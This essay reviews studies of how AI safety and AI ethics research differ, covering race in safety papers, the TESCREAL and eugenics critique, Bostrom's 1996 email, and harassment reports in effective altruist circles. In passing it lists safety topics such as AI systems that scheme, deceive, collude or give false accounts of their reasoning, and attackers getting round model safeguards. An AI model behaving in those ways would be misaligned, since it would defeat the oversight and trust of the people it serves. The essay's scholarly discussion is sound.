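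The expected number of safety papers naming Black communities could be lower still, because the four machine learning conferences published most of the safety papers but only five of the 77 ethics papers that name Black communities. In the extreme case, where every safety paper outside the ethics conferences had appeared at those four, the expected number would be about nine, and the chance of finding none by luck would still be less than 1 in 7,000. So the gap is real, but its size depends on the comparison, and some of it reflects what machine learning conferences publish, whoever writes the papers.

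More than 98 percent of AI ethics papers do not name Black communities either. Even among the 254 papers that focus on race, 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities." Silva and Oduro say they do not consider AI ethics faultless.

### How the definitions affect the results

Some of the gap between the fields follows from how Silva and Oduro defined them. They count research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper showing that a chatbot gives worse advice to Black users therefore usually counts as ethics, even if the researcher works on a safety team. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the result is "partly true by construction" and defend the rule by arguing that AI companies draw the same line in their safety frameworks.

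To avoid this problem, they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class label. The first, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it, because the rule has already moved most papers about racial bias out of the safety class. The second is more convincing. The model separately recorded whether each race-focused abstract described the harm in the language of safety or of ethics, and only three of the 254 used any safety language. The third is publication venue, and most race-focused papers appeared at ethics conferences. These last two results show that people who study racial harm seldom call it a safety problem, but they are weaker evidence of what safety researchers care about.

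The figure for harm to people needs even more caution. Under the coding rules, a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing an AI from killing everyone could be coded as mentioning no such harm. Ethics is by definition the study of harm to people and groups, which guaranteed it a high percentage. The contrast between 11 and 78 percent does show that safety abstracts rarely mention discrimination, lost jobs or invaded privacy, but not that safety researchers are indifferent to people.

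Papers within safety also differ widely in how often they discuss harm to people, and those on more technical subjects do so less. It comes up in only 2 percent of interpretability papers, but in 22 percent of red-teaming papers, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and in 46 percent of papers on auditing.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as "safety." Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro, one that includes most work on making AI systems robust. Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets and found that their own safety class contained only 27 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. Most of the others were classed as reliability or general machine learning, where nobody checked for race. A broader definition might have turned up some safety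 papers about Black communities.

Finally, the language model read only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that tests a model on several racial groups but reports the results only in the body. This affects both fields, but probably safety more, because race is rarely the main subject of a safety paper and so is less likely to appear in the abstract. The labels seem fairly reliable. A second language model almost always agreed about which abstracts name Black communities. One of the researchers checked the disagreements, and every error they found in the original labels was a paper the first model had missed.

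### Who wrote the papers?

Silva and Oduro did not record the race or gender of any author, so their findings are not direct evidence about the makeup of the field. To show that makeup decides which harms the field studies, someone would have to link authors' race and gender to the harms those authors study.

The limited evidence on race does not support the simple claim that the whiter field pays less attention to it. Acuna and Liang estimate that the main AI ethics conferences had a higher share of white authors than leading computer science conferences did. About 97 percent of safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language conferences. If their authors resemble the other people who publish there, AI safety, which ignores race, is less white than AI ethics, which studies it. That is a large assumption, and the estimates are old and inferred from authors' names.

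The growth of safety research supports the same conclusion. The field published 38 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so most of the people writing them must be new to it. Yet the share of papers that mention harm to people rose only from 10.6 percent in the first three years to 11.3 percent in the last three. The newcomers were probably more varied than the founders, though nobody has measured this. If they were, their arrival made little difference to that share. This is a problem for Crawford's version of the argument, and it fits Wynter's better, since newcomers who accept a definition of safety would be expected to work within it.

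Gender may affect which harms are studied more than race does. Among applicants to the MATS fellowship, men leaned toward interpretability and women toward governance. The conferences published 761 safety papers on interpretability and 21 on policy and governance. But the imbalance would probably be similar whatever the researchers' gender, because the conferences select mainly for technical results.

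The papers safety researchers publish also don't match what the standpoint argument predicts. If visions of an AI apocalypse had drawn comfortable men to the field, many of their papers should be about it. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave well make up 72 percent.

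The 1.3 percent figure understates the field's interest in catastrophe. Many researchers study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive AI before it does damage. Much of the work on control and dangerous capabilities also appears in company reports, preprints and forum posts, which Silva and Oduro left out. Even so, most of these papers look like ordinary machine learning research on problems that can be tested on a computer. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Researchers who prefer problems with measurable answers would leave race out of safety papers whatever their own race.

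Silva's count of how many safety papers name Black communities is itself one piece of evidence for Crawford's view. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and none of the big AI laboratories is known to have published such a count.

A proper test would involve surveying safety researchers about their backgrounds and comparing people with the same training and similar jobs. If Black researchers or women still chose different problems from their white or male colleagues, the field's racial and gender makeup would matter independently of training and jobs. If the differences disappeared, training and employers would be the better explanation.

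### Division of labor

Safety researchers could say that they leave racial bias to others because others study it better, not because they think it is unimportant. On this view, the absence of papers on racial bias is no more troubling than the absence of papers about runaway AI at a conference on housing discrimination.

The two fields consist of largely separate groups of people. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorships stayed inside one field. With two groups of roughly equal size, random pairing would have produced about 50 percent.

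Roytburg and Miller's other results suggest a less dramatic split. They classified papers by vocabulary, using a list of terms for each field. The safety list included "corrigibility" and "reward hacking". Of the authors with two or more papers, 51 percent had used terms from both lists and were counted as mixed. The published percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation excluded these authors or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice could make the fields look further apart than they are.

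Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking the two sides. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most research networks have a few very well-connected people, so the high figure is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is a better sign of distance between the fields.

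Co-authorship cannot show why people stay apart. Chemists mostly write with chemists, and they need not dislike biologists to do so.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the two fields study. It covers 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies from a long list.

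Many subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers studied management by algorithm at work, data collected without consent, unequal environmental damage, and people's lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers studied attackers who tamper with the rewards an AI system learns from, and AI systems that collude with one another, improve themselves or give a false account of their reasoning. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns that both fields share, though they usually approach them differently:

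| Shared concern | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Can the people affected understand and use the explanation? | What is happening inside the model, and can we monitor it? |
| Poorly specified systems | Do people and the system misunderstand each other in practice? | Did the designers specify the wrong requirements? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests capture fairness? | Do the tests capture misuse and uncontrollable abilities? |
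| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Hidden training data | Where did the data come from, and was using it legal? | What has the model memorized, and what can it do as a result? |
| Changing conditions | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does a working system keep working? |
| Malicious use | Can people use AI to impersonate others or carry out unethical commands? | Can attackers get around a model's safeguards? |

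The fields' remedies also overlap, since both try to work out what people value and get AI systems to respect it. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers almost never do. They also found hardly any safety research on detecting or reducing bias, which agrees with Silva and Oduro's count.

Safety and ethics research may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that the wording of safety abstracts has grown closer to that of ethics papers over the years, but they caution that some of this could come from researchers using AI to write, which makes everyone's prose more alike. Only one person did the labeling for their study, and it left out "sociotechnical safety," a newer approach that combines social science with safety research. That omission probably made the fields look more separate.

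Specialization explains a lot, but it is a good defense only if someone studies the problems between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that anyone reliably does. They warn that when one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment, problems at the boundary can be missed and each field may reinvent the other's ideas.

Silva and Oduro give the example of work to stop language models from producing abuse. Developers train the models to avoid toxic text and use other programs to detect it. In several studies since 2020, researchers have found that these methods can harm minority users, especially people who speak African American English. For instance, a program that treats the dialect as a sign of abuse will block harmless sentences. The methods are meant to make AI safer, and at least some of the harm falls on Black people, but the researchers who found it presented their work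 as ethics rather than safety.

The heart surgeon comparison fails here because surgery doesn't cause malaria, but it does have side effects, and surgeons study them. Race is not a major topic in any of the 91 safety papers in the count on evaluating harmful or untrustworthy output, although that category explicitly covers biased and unfair responses. This is partly because the sorting rule put most bias research under ethics. But if the people who build safety methods leave the study of side effects to another field, they may not learn about them until the methods are already in use.

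Moving research on race into AI safety would not necessarily help. Silva and Oduro warn against reading their findings as a case for absorbing that research "on safety's existing terms." Safety researchers rely mostly on automated tests, while much of the evidence of harm to Black communities came from talking to people, auditing systems and studying them in use. A safety team that added a race category to its benchmark but never spoke to anyone who uses the dialect could easily miss the problem again.

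## Does AI safety descend from eugenics and race science?

Several founders of AI safety were transhumanists, and the man who popularized the word "transhumanism" was a leading British eugenicist. Gebru and Torres build on that connection in an April 2024 article in the journal First Monday. Their article, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the thinking behind the push for AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century." It adds that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The historical connection is real, but much stronger for a few founders than for the people who work on AI safety now.

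Gebru and Torres mainly attack the effort to build AGI. Their criticism extends to AI safety because some of the first people to warn about AGI belonged to the same circles as those who wanted to build it, and often hoped for AGI too.

### The argument step by step

Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL to a wide readership in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The T stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Torres considers the next three movements variations on that idea. Extropians, the first organized transhumanists, wanted intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until change is too fast for humans to understand. Cosmists hope that AIs and uploaded human minds will spread through the universe and re-engineer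 it. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

The table separates the history in Gebru and Torres's argument from the conclusions they draw. It relies on two summaries of their article: Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* and Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics | Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Eugenicists wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. California sterilized people by force from 1909 to 1979. | Little; this is standard history |
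| Transhumanism | The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the idea under that name in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. | Modern transhumanism is a second wave of eugenics |
| One bundle | Some leading figures and donors have ties to several of the seven movements. | The seven form a single worldview |
| Ranking by intelligence | Some prominent members have made racist claims about intelligence or proposed scoring people by IQ. | The eugenicists' prejudices are widespread in these movements |
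| Utopia | Some founders of AGI research hoped it would produce "posthumans" and a paradise. | That hope drives the race to build AGI, which therefore continues the eugenic project |

### Is transhumanism a kind of eugenics?

Early eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. Genetic engineering later raised the possibility of changing people within one generation and leaving the choice to parents instead of the state. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics." In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres said that transhumanism is uncontroversially a version of it, and that it would restrict people's freedom in practice.

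In *Apology for an Old Email*, a statement from January 2023, Bostrom said that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" and recalled the atrocities committed in its name. He also said that he favors wide parental choice over genetic screening and selection, including for some enhancements. He and Torres therefore largely agree about what he supports but disagree about what to call it. People who think eugenics was evil because it was coercive will see his position as a clean break from it, while those who think the evil lay in sorting human beings into better and worse stock will see the same idea expressed more politely.

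Huxley co-wrote *We Europeans*, a 1935 book attacking Nazi race theory. Yet in 1962 he was still telling scientists that civilization was becoming "dysgenic," meaning that the wrong people were having the most children. He was a eugenicist who opposed some race science, so drawing on his ideas doesn't necessarily mean drawing on theories of white superiority.

Torres finds Huxley's worry again in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which listed the possibility that humanity would "evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species." This is one of the clearest continuities between the eugenicists and a founder of AI safety. But Torres's essay leaves out what Bostrom went on to say, that human evolution is far too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it.

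### The same people and the same donors

Bostrom is Torres's best example of overlap among the seven movements. He took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky also came from the Extropian movement, before he co-founded his institute and started LessWrong.

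AI safety groups and AI companies have also shared funders. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, according to Globaia. In 2010 Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's investment in DeepMind at Thiel's mansion, after the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. So people worried about AGI helped pay for some of the first companies that set out to build it, and one can find that troubling without accepting a theory about eugenics.

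Other links are much looser. Open Philanthropy gave a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises Musk's company xAI, but Globaia lists the grant under xAI.

Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so this very broad definition would include an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and cares about future generations but has never read about transhumanism. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects that effective altruism goes back to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, not to eugenics. He writes that he and most effective altruists he knows could not say what roughly half of the seven movements are.

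Gebru accepts part of this. In the 2023 conversation she said that the last four letters of TESCREAL need not involve transhumanism, although she saw the same urge to maximize some measure of value in all seven movements. That shared urge, which economists also have, is a much weaker connection than common descent from eugenics.

### Race, intelligence and Bostrom's email

The most damaging evidence about race comes from the Extropians' mailing list. In 1996 Bostrom, then a student in London, wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added, "I like that sentence and think it is true." According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he also wrote that he did not dislike Black people but thought they probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general. He then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the original sentence.

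Torres later found the email. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology. He called the email "disgusting," said he had first apologized within 24 hours of writing it, and said it did not accurately represent his views "then or now." That last claim is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he said he thought the sentence was true. He wrote that he would leave the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups to others, because it was not his field. He also called it a "huge moral travesty" that unequal education, nutrition and health care hold people back.

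Effective altruists argued bitterly over the apology. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, Habiba Banu wrote that the email would have been offensive in the 1990s too, and called the apology defensive. Someone else on the same forum, in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, thought the apology read as though he might still hold such views "to some degree." A commenter replied to Banu that Bostrom had no duty to lie about evidence the commenter considered ambiguous. That reply may trouble critics more than the email does, because it appeared in 2023 on a forum central to effective altruism.

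After an investigation, Oxford University told Bostrom in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist," according to a passage he has since posted. The university also found his apology sincere. According to his *CV*, his Oxford posts ended in 2024, the year Oxford closed his institute.

Torres has published messages from the list in which leading Extropians other than Bostrom rank races by intelligence, and members worry that the press might call them neo-Nazis. The list helped shape two founders of AI safety, and people could say such things on it and remain members. Readers can learn a good deal from this about the Extropians of the 1990s, but its bearing on people who took up AI safety 25 years later is much less clear, since most of them were children at the time or not yet born.

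Critics have some newer evidence. Torres says that several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray approvingly. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes may partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and for work on global poverty or climate change. The system did not mention race, but it resembled Galton's thinking in using a test score to help measure a person's value to the cause.

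"Intelligence" has a different meaning in arguments about AI risk. Häggström's argument requires only that a machine be much better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, such as persuasion, planning and breaking into computers. It does not depend on whether those skills form a single quantity, are inherited, or differ between groups of people.

### Beckstead's paragraph

Torres had attacked longtermism before the acronym existed. In essays from 2021, they argued that anyone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake can excuse almost any harm to people alive now. They cited Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters of the past were, in the long run, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." They also publicized a paragraph from *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation in philosophy at Rutgers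 University.

Beckstead argued that what matters most is how our descendants develop over millions of years or longer. He therefore distinguished the immediate benefit of saving a life from its "ripple effects," the later consequences for everybody else. He reasoned that saving someone in a rich country may have larger ripple effects, because people there tend to innovate more and be more economically productive. So it seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

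Torres read this as support for white supremacy, because rich countries are disproportionately white. Beckstead's defenders answer that other things are very far from equal. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000 in a poor country and for $1 million in a rich one. Even on Beckstead's reasoning, the charity should work in the rich country only if each life saved there did more than 200 times as much good. Beckstead also set aside questions of justice and of how much the present generation should sacrifice.

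Beckstead's own career choices suggest the same thing. According to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge part of their income to charity, and in its early years dealt only with global poverty. GiveWell is best known for recommending charities that save lives in poor countries.

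In context, Beckstead was not calling for the poor to be abandoned, but his paragraph is still not harmless. He was ranking people's lives partly by how much their countries produce, and he did not ask how those countries became rich. His reasoning may also work against his own goal of protecting the future, because greater inequality could make the world less stable. No longtermist appears to have proposed moving aid from poor countries to rich ones on this basis, although Manheim's point about money and careers leaving global health still applies.

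### The promise of paradise

Gebru told Torres that working on the article convinced her the link to eugenics was "direct." Reading Ben Goertzel changed her mind. Goertzel popularized the term AGI in a 2007 book and wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI." In his *Cosmist Manifesto* he predicted that humans would merge with technology and begin "a new phase of the evolution of our species." Her evidence for the link is good in Goertzel's case, but he builds AI and has little patience with people who want to slow it down, so he is an odd basis for a conclusion about AI safety.

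Hopes of this kind did help to start the AGI industry, but it is harder to say whether they still drive it. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits, and since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, profit alone could explain most of the spending. Meta is a useful test case because its chief AI scientist in 2022, Yann LeCun, was one of the best-known skeptics of extinction from AI. That year Meta released Galactica, a general-purpose model for scientific work, and withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

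Gebru and Torres use Galactica to make an engineering argument. Engineers can test whether a program is safe when it has a defined job, such as translating one language or detecting one crop disease, but they can't test a system meant to do anything against every possible use. This may be their best argument, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

The promise of paradise is also connected to the savior complex. Gebru recalled her anger when OpenAI was announced in 2015: "It was this Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people." That appears to be the closest she has come to saying "savior complex," and she was describing a company, not safety researchers. Torres gives an example from AI safety itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that caped crusaders cannot save the world and that "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" must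 do it. Few statements by safety researchers match the critics' description so closely, though this one is more than a decade old and praises three professions rather than one man.

### Hughes and Sennesh's reply

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh responded from the left in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL." Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom, so he has a stake in the dispute. He and Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, share some of Gebru and Torres's objections to these philosophies and more of their objections to the billionaires who like them.

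Hughes and Sennesh argue that Gebru and Torres connect people and institutions the way conspiracy theorists do, until a loose set of ideas looks like a plot. They also say that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym TESCREAL hides. A socialist can want everyone to have access to technology that extends life and improves health, and want the public to own it. They warn that if the left treats all such hopes as eugenics, it will have nothing to say about what people should do with new technologies. They were still arguing against the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

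"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres describe public friendships, donations and books and do not allege a secret plan. The point about progressive wings is better. If a libertarian billionaire and a socialist can both be transhumanists, we can infer little about someone's politics from their transhumanism.

### Do builders and opponents belong together?

Yudkowsky thinks that AGI would kill everyone and wants an international ban, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centers. The investor Marc Andreessen calls developing AI "a moral obligation" and opposes delay. Torres puts both men in the bundle. (Andreessen seemed to enjoy this, and for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.)

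Torres replies to skeptics that the two camps disagree about the odds of disaster but hope for similar futures. Both imagine people or their digital descendants becoming immortal and settling space. DAIR quotes Torres as calling the two sides' visions of the future "more or less identical." In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an otherwise hostile essay, Brennan agrees that the acronym can help outsiders notice such shared assumptions, but objects that Torres treats everyone who believes one of these ideas as if they believed all of them.

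Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen on the question governments have to decide. The bundle may explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both find AGI so important, but it can't be used to predict which of them wants to ban it.

### Can someone fear AI without these beliefs?

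The worry that machines might escape human control is older than any of the organized movements in the acronym. In 1951 Alan Turing said people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that anyone who builds a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they want, a problem alignment researchers are still working on.

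The fear also doesn't depend on counting future people. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive within a few decades, that is 80 million deaths on average, which would justify great effort even if nobody were ever born again. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, a number large enough to make any present concern look tiny. But Brennan notes that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, so they don't need to multiply a tiny probability by a huge number.

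Gebru herself says that Hinton and Bengio did not come from the bundle. She says Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, and wonders whether scientists are drawn to such beliefs because they "want to feel super important." Bengio might equally have heard a good argument. Regardless of who first suggested the idea to him, his change of mind shows that a person can reach this conclusion after a long career outside transhumanism.

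Transhumanist and longtermist premises matter more when people decide what to do about the danger. Someone who thinks AGI is the only way to a posthuman paradise may consider a small risk of extinction worth taking. Someone who wants an ordinary future for their grandchildren has much less reason to take it. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that "doom" was the default outcome, yet still thought people should eventually build a safe superintelligence. Critics are right to ask safety researchers what kind of future they want to protect.

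### Torres's answer and later writing

Torres belonged to these movements for years as a longtermist, and says they left after reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than they had hoped, and studying utopian movements that turned violent. When Midlane (2025) asked in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* why they had started a podcast on the subject, Torres replied, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" and then admitted that this was a bit grandiose.

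Torres argues that the world is full of bizarre ideologies but few have this much power. Torres claims that the most influential members often hold the most extreme views, not that every member does. Gebru and Torres also concede in their article that many people working on AGI do not share these beliefs. With these concessions, the argument is about leaders and donors rather than the typical safety researcher, which makes it easier to defend.

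Torres has since put more weight on where the ideas lead than on where they came from. The Center for Genetics and Society, a nonprofit critical of human genetic engineering, reposted the introduction to an interview in which Torres accuses Silicon Valley of "human extinctionist preferences." Torres argues that a future run by digital posthumans may have no place for human beings. This charge doesn't depend on any link to Galton. It applies to people who would welcome such successors, but not to people who campaign against AGI because, like Torres, they fear it would replace us.

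### What would a shared ancestry show?

Many fields and movements have roots in eugenics. Turda (2022), in *Legacies of Eugenics*, describes how doctors, religious leaders and politicians across the political spectrum took it up after 1900. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers now routinely use these methods to measure racial discrimination. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces part of the critics' own argument, Gebru and Torres's talk of a secular religion, to theological disputes of the early and mid-20th century.

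Demography is a closer comparison. Sear (2021), in *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, writes that demographers were heavily involved in the eugenics movement and largely rejected its ideas in the decades after the Second World War. Few people would now call a demographer a eugenicist for counting births in Nigeria. But Sear warns that eugenic thinking never entirely left academia and has begun to return, so a field with this history has reason to keep checking its work for eugenic ideas.

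Ancestry is therefore a reason to look for inherited assumptions, but it doesn't prove that anyone holds them. Using it to judge whether AI is dangerous would be the genetic fallacy, which a later section covers. An assumption would have to pass from the founders to people working now through what they read, whom they hire or what donors reward. The high value placed on intelligence could plausibly be one such assumption. However, respondents to the 2024 survey of alignment researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers would call intelligence the most important quality in a researcher. This suggests that the field has a worse reputation for ranking people by intelligence than its members' views justify.

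Nobody appears to have asked safety researchers, anonymously, what they believe about race, genes and intelligence. A survey could ask them and other AI researchers with similar training the same questions. If safety researchers were more likely to believe in innate racial differences, especially those who had spent longest in the older communities, Gebru and Torres's account of the founders would also describe the field. If they answered like other AI researchers, the founders' views on race, including those from the Extropians' mailing list, would not have been passed down to the field today.

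## How have women and people of color been treated, and whose warnings were heard?

What Extropians wrote about race in the 1990s is weak evidence of how people in AI treat one another now. Critics of that treatment make two complaints, one about who gets credit and one about men's conduct. They say that women, many of them Black or brown, documented AI's harms years before famous men raised the alarm, and that technology companies ignored these women or pushed them out. Women in effective altruist and rationalist circles also say that men harassed or assaulted them and that the community protected the men. The complaint about credit mostly concerns Google and the press, while the one about conduct bears more directly on AI safety because much of the field's early staff came from those circles.

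### The women who warned first

Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a reprint of the American magazine's August feature, profiled five researchers: Gebru, Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan. Noble typed "Black girls" into Google while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces, and got racist pornography. In 2018 she published a book about racism in search engines. Chowdhury led a team at Twitter that found the site's image-cropping program focused more on white women's faces than on the faces of people of color.

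Gangadharan, a professor at the London School of Economics, studies people whom automated systems shut out. In 2018 a colleague of hers interviewed an older Black woman in Los Angeles who could not get housing because of her score on a "vulnerability index." The woman appealed several times and got a review only after she cornered a city official at a public event.

Geoffrey Hinton became the most famous person warning about AI when he left Google in May 2023. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, told Fortune (2023) she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade of influence there, especially after Gebru lost her job.

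Meredith Whittaker was harsher. She had organized Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and says the company forced her out in 2019. (Google says she chose to leave.) In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour." She argued that senior people who stay silent when a company punishes a colleague are endorsing the punishment. She also said that the earliest and most concrete warnings had generally come from women, particularly women of color, but that people took the subject seriously once they heard it "from the father." (Journalists often call Hinton the godfather of AI.)

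Hinton did not respond to Fast Company, but he told Rolling Stone that he had no interactions with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that he abandoned her, since accounts of her departure conflict. It is a weaker answer to Whittaker, because a senior scientist could have asked Google to protect employees who raise concerns without taking a side on Gebru's email. Hinton also told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, which would apply much more to researchers with less money and fame than he had.

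### Did anyone listen?

Governments often listened to these women. President Biden invited Buolamwini to a private discussion of AI in the summer of 2023, and she told him about Robert Williams, a Black man whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. That August, the White House supported an event co-led by Chowdhury's nonprofit, where thousands of people looked for flaws in eight companies' language models.

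Their employers' record is worse. Twitter eliminated Chowdhury's team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Jeff Dean apologized in 2021 for how Google had handled Gebru's exit, and Google changed its procedures for research and departures. But Google never released the results of its investigation, according to Rolling Stone India.

The feature also asks how the risk of extinction would have changed if people had listened to Gebru. This treats two different warnings as one. The women documented discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor, while Hinton warned that machines might take over. Gebru and Whittaker reject his prediction, so they can't deserve credit for making it first. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have a much better claim to that credit. Still, some of what Gebru wanted might have helped with both dangers. A company that let its researchers publish criticism of large language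 models, and took time to answer it, would probably have built them more slowly.

Yudkowsky's history also makes it harder to explain the women's treatment by race and gender alone. He is a white man, and mainstream scientists dismissed him too. In Transformer's late-2025 essay *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe." Unlike Gebru and Yudkowsky, Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and was criticizing a technology he had helped invent. ChatGPT had also just made AI front-page news when he spoke out.

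Prestige therefore explains much of the difference, but people did not have an equal chance to gain it. Gebru recalls seeing four or five Black people at AI conferences attended by thousands. With so few Black researchers, the field was unlikely to have a Black "godfather" in 2023.

Chowdhury connects the dispute over credit to the savior complex. She summarizes the doomers as saying that they will build a technology that could kill everyone and that "the only people skilled to address this work are us." This description fits Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who were running AI companies when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction, better than Hinton, who had just left one.

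### The harassment reports of 2023

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had made allegations ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and with people they had told soon afterward. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek reported allegations by eight women in the overlapping rationalist scene, who also said people there had played down misconduct.

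Some of this involved AI researchers. Sonia Joseph told TIME about a dinner in 2018, when she was 22 and starting a career in AI research. A prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, argued that "pedophilic relationships" between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. She felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed hearing about it from her.

Joseph also came closer than the better-known critics to accusing the field of a savior complex. "It's this white knight savior complex," she said of effective altruism. In her view, its members think they are better than others because they see themselves as more rational. She objected to how they treat people, regardless of which risks they study. The women who spoke to TIME described the movement's lofty goals as a moral shield, because a man trying to save humanity can pass for a good person however he behaves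 in private.

One example is a dispute at a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. Two women accused the man who co-led the house of sexual misconduct, which he denied. One of the women recalled a mediator warning that the worst possible outcome would be the destruction of his career. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words, that she believed the women, and that she had not acted as the man's defender. The man eventually resigned as co-leader.

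The residents also tried to reason about the accusation with numbers. One estimated that 1 to 10 percent of people have committed sexual assault, and concluded that the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27 and 96 percent. Those figures fit a household of about 31 people. The chance that at least one of them has committed assault is 1 − 0.99<sup>31</sup>, or about 27 percent, at the low estimate and 1 − 0.9<sup>31</sup>, or about 96 percent, at the high one.

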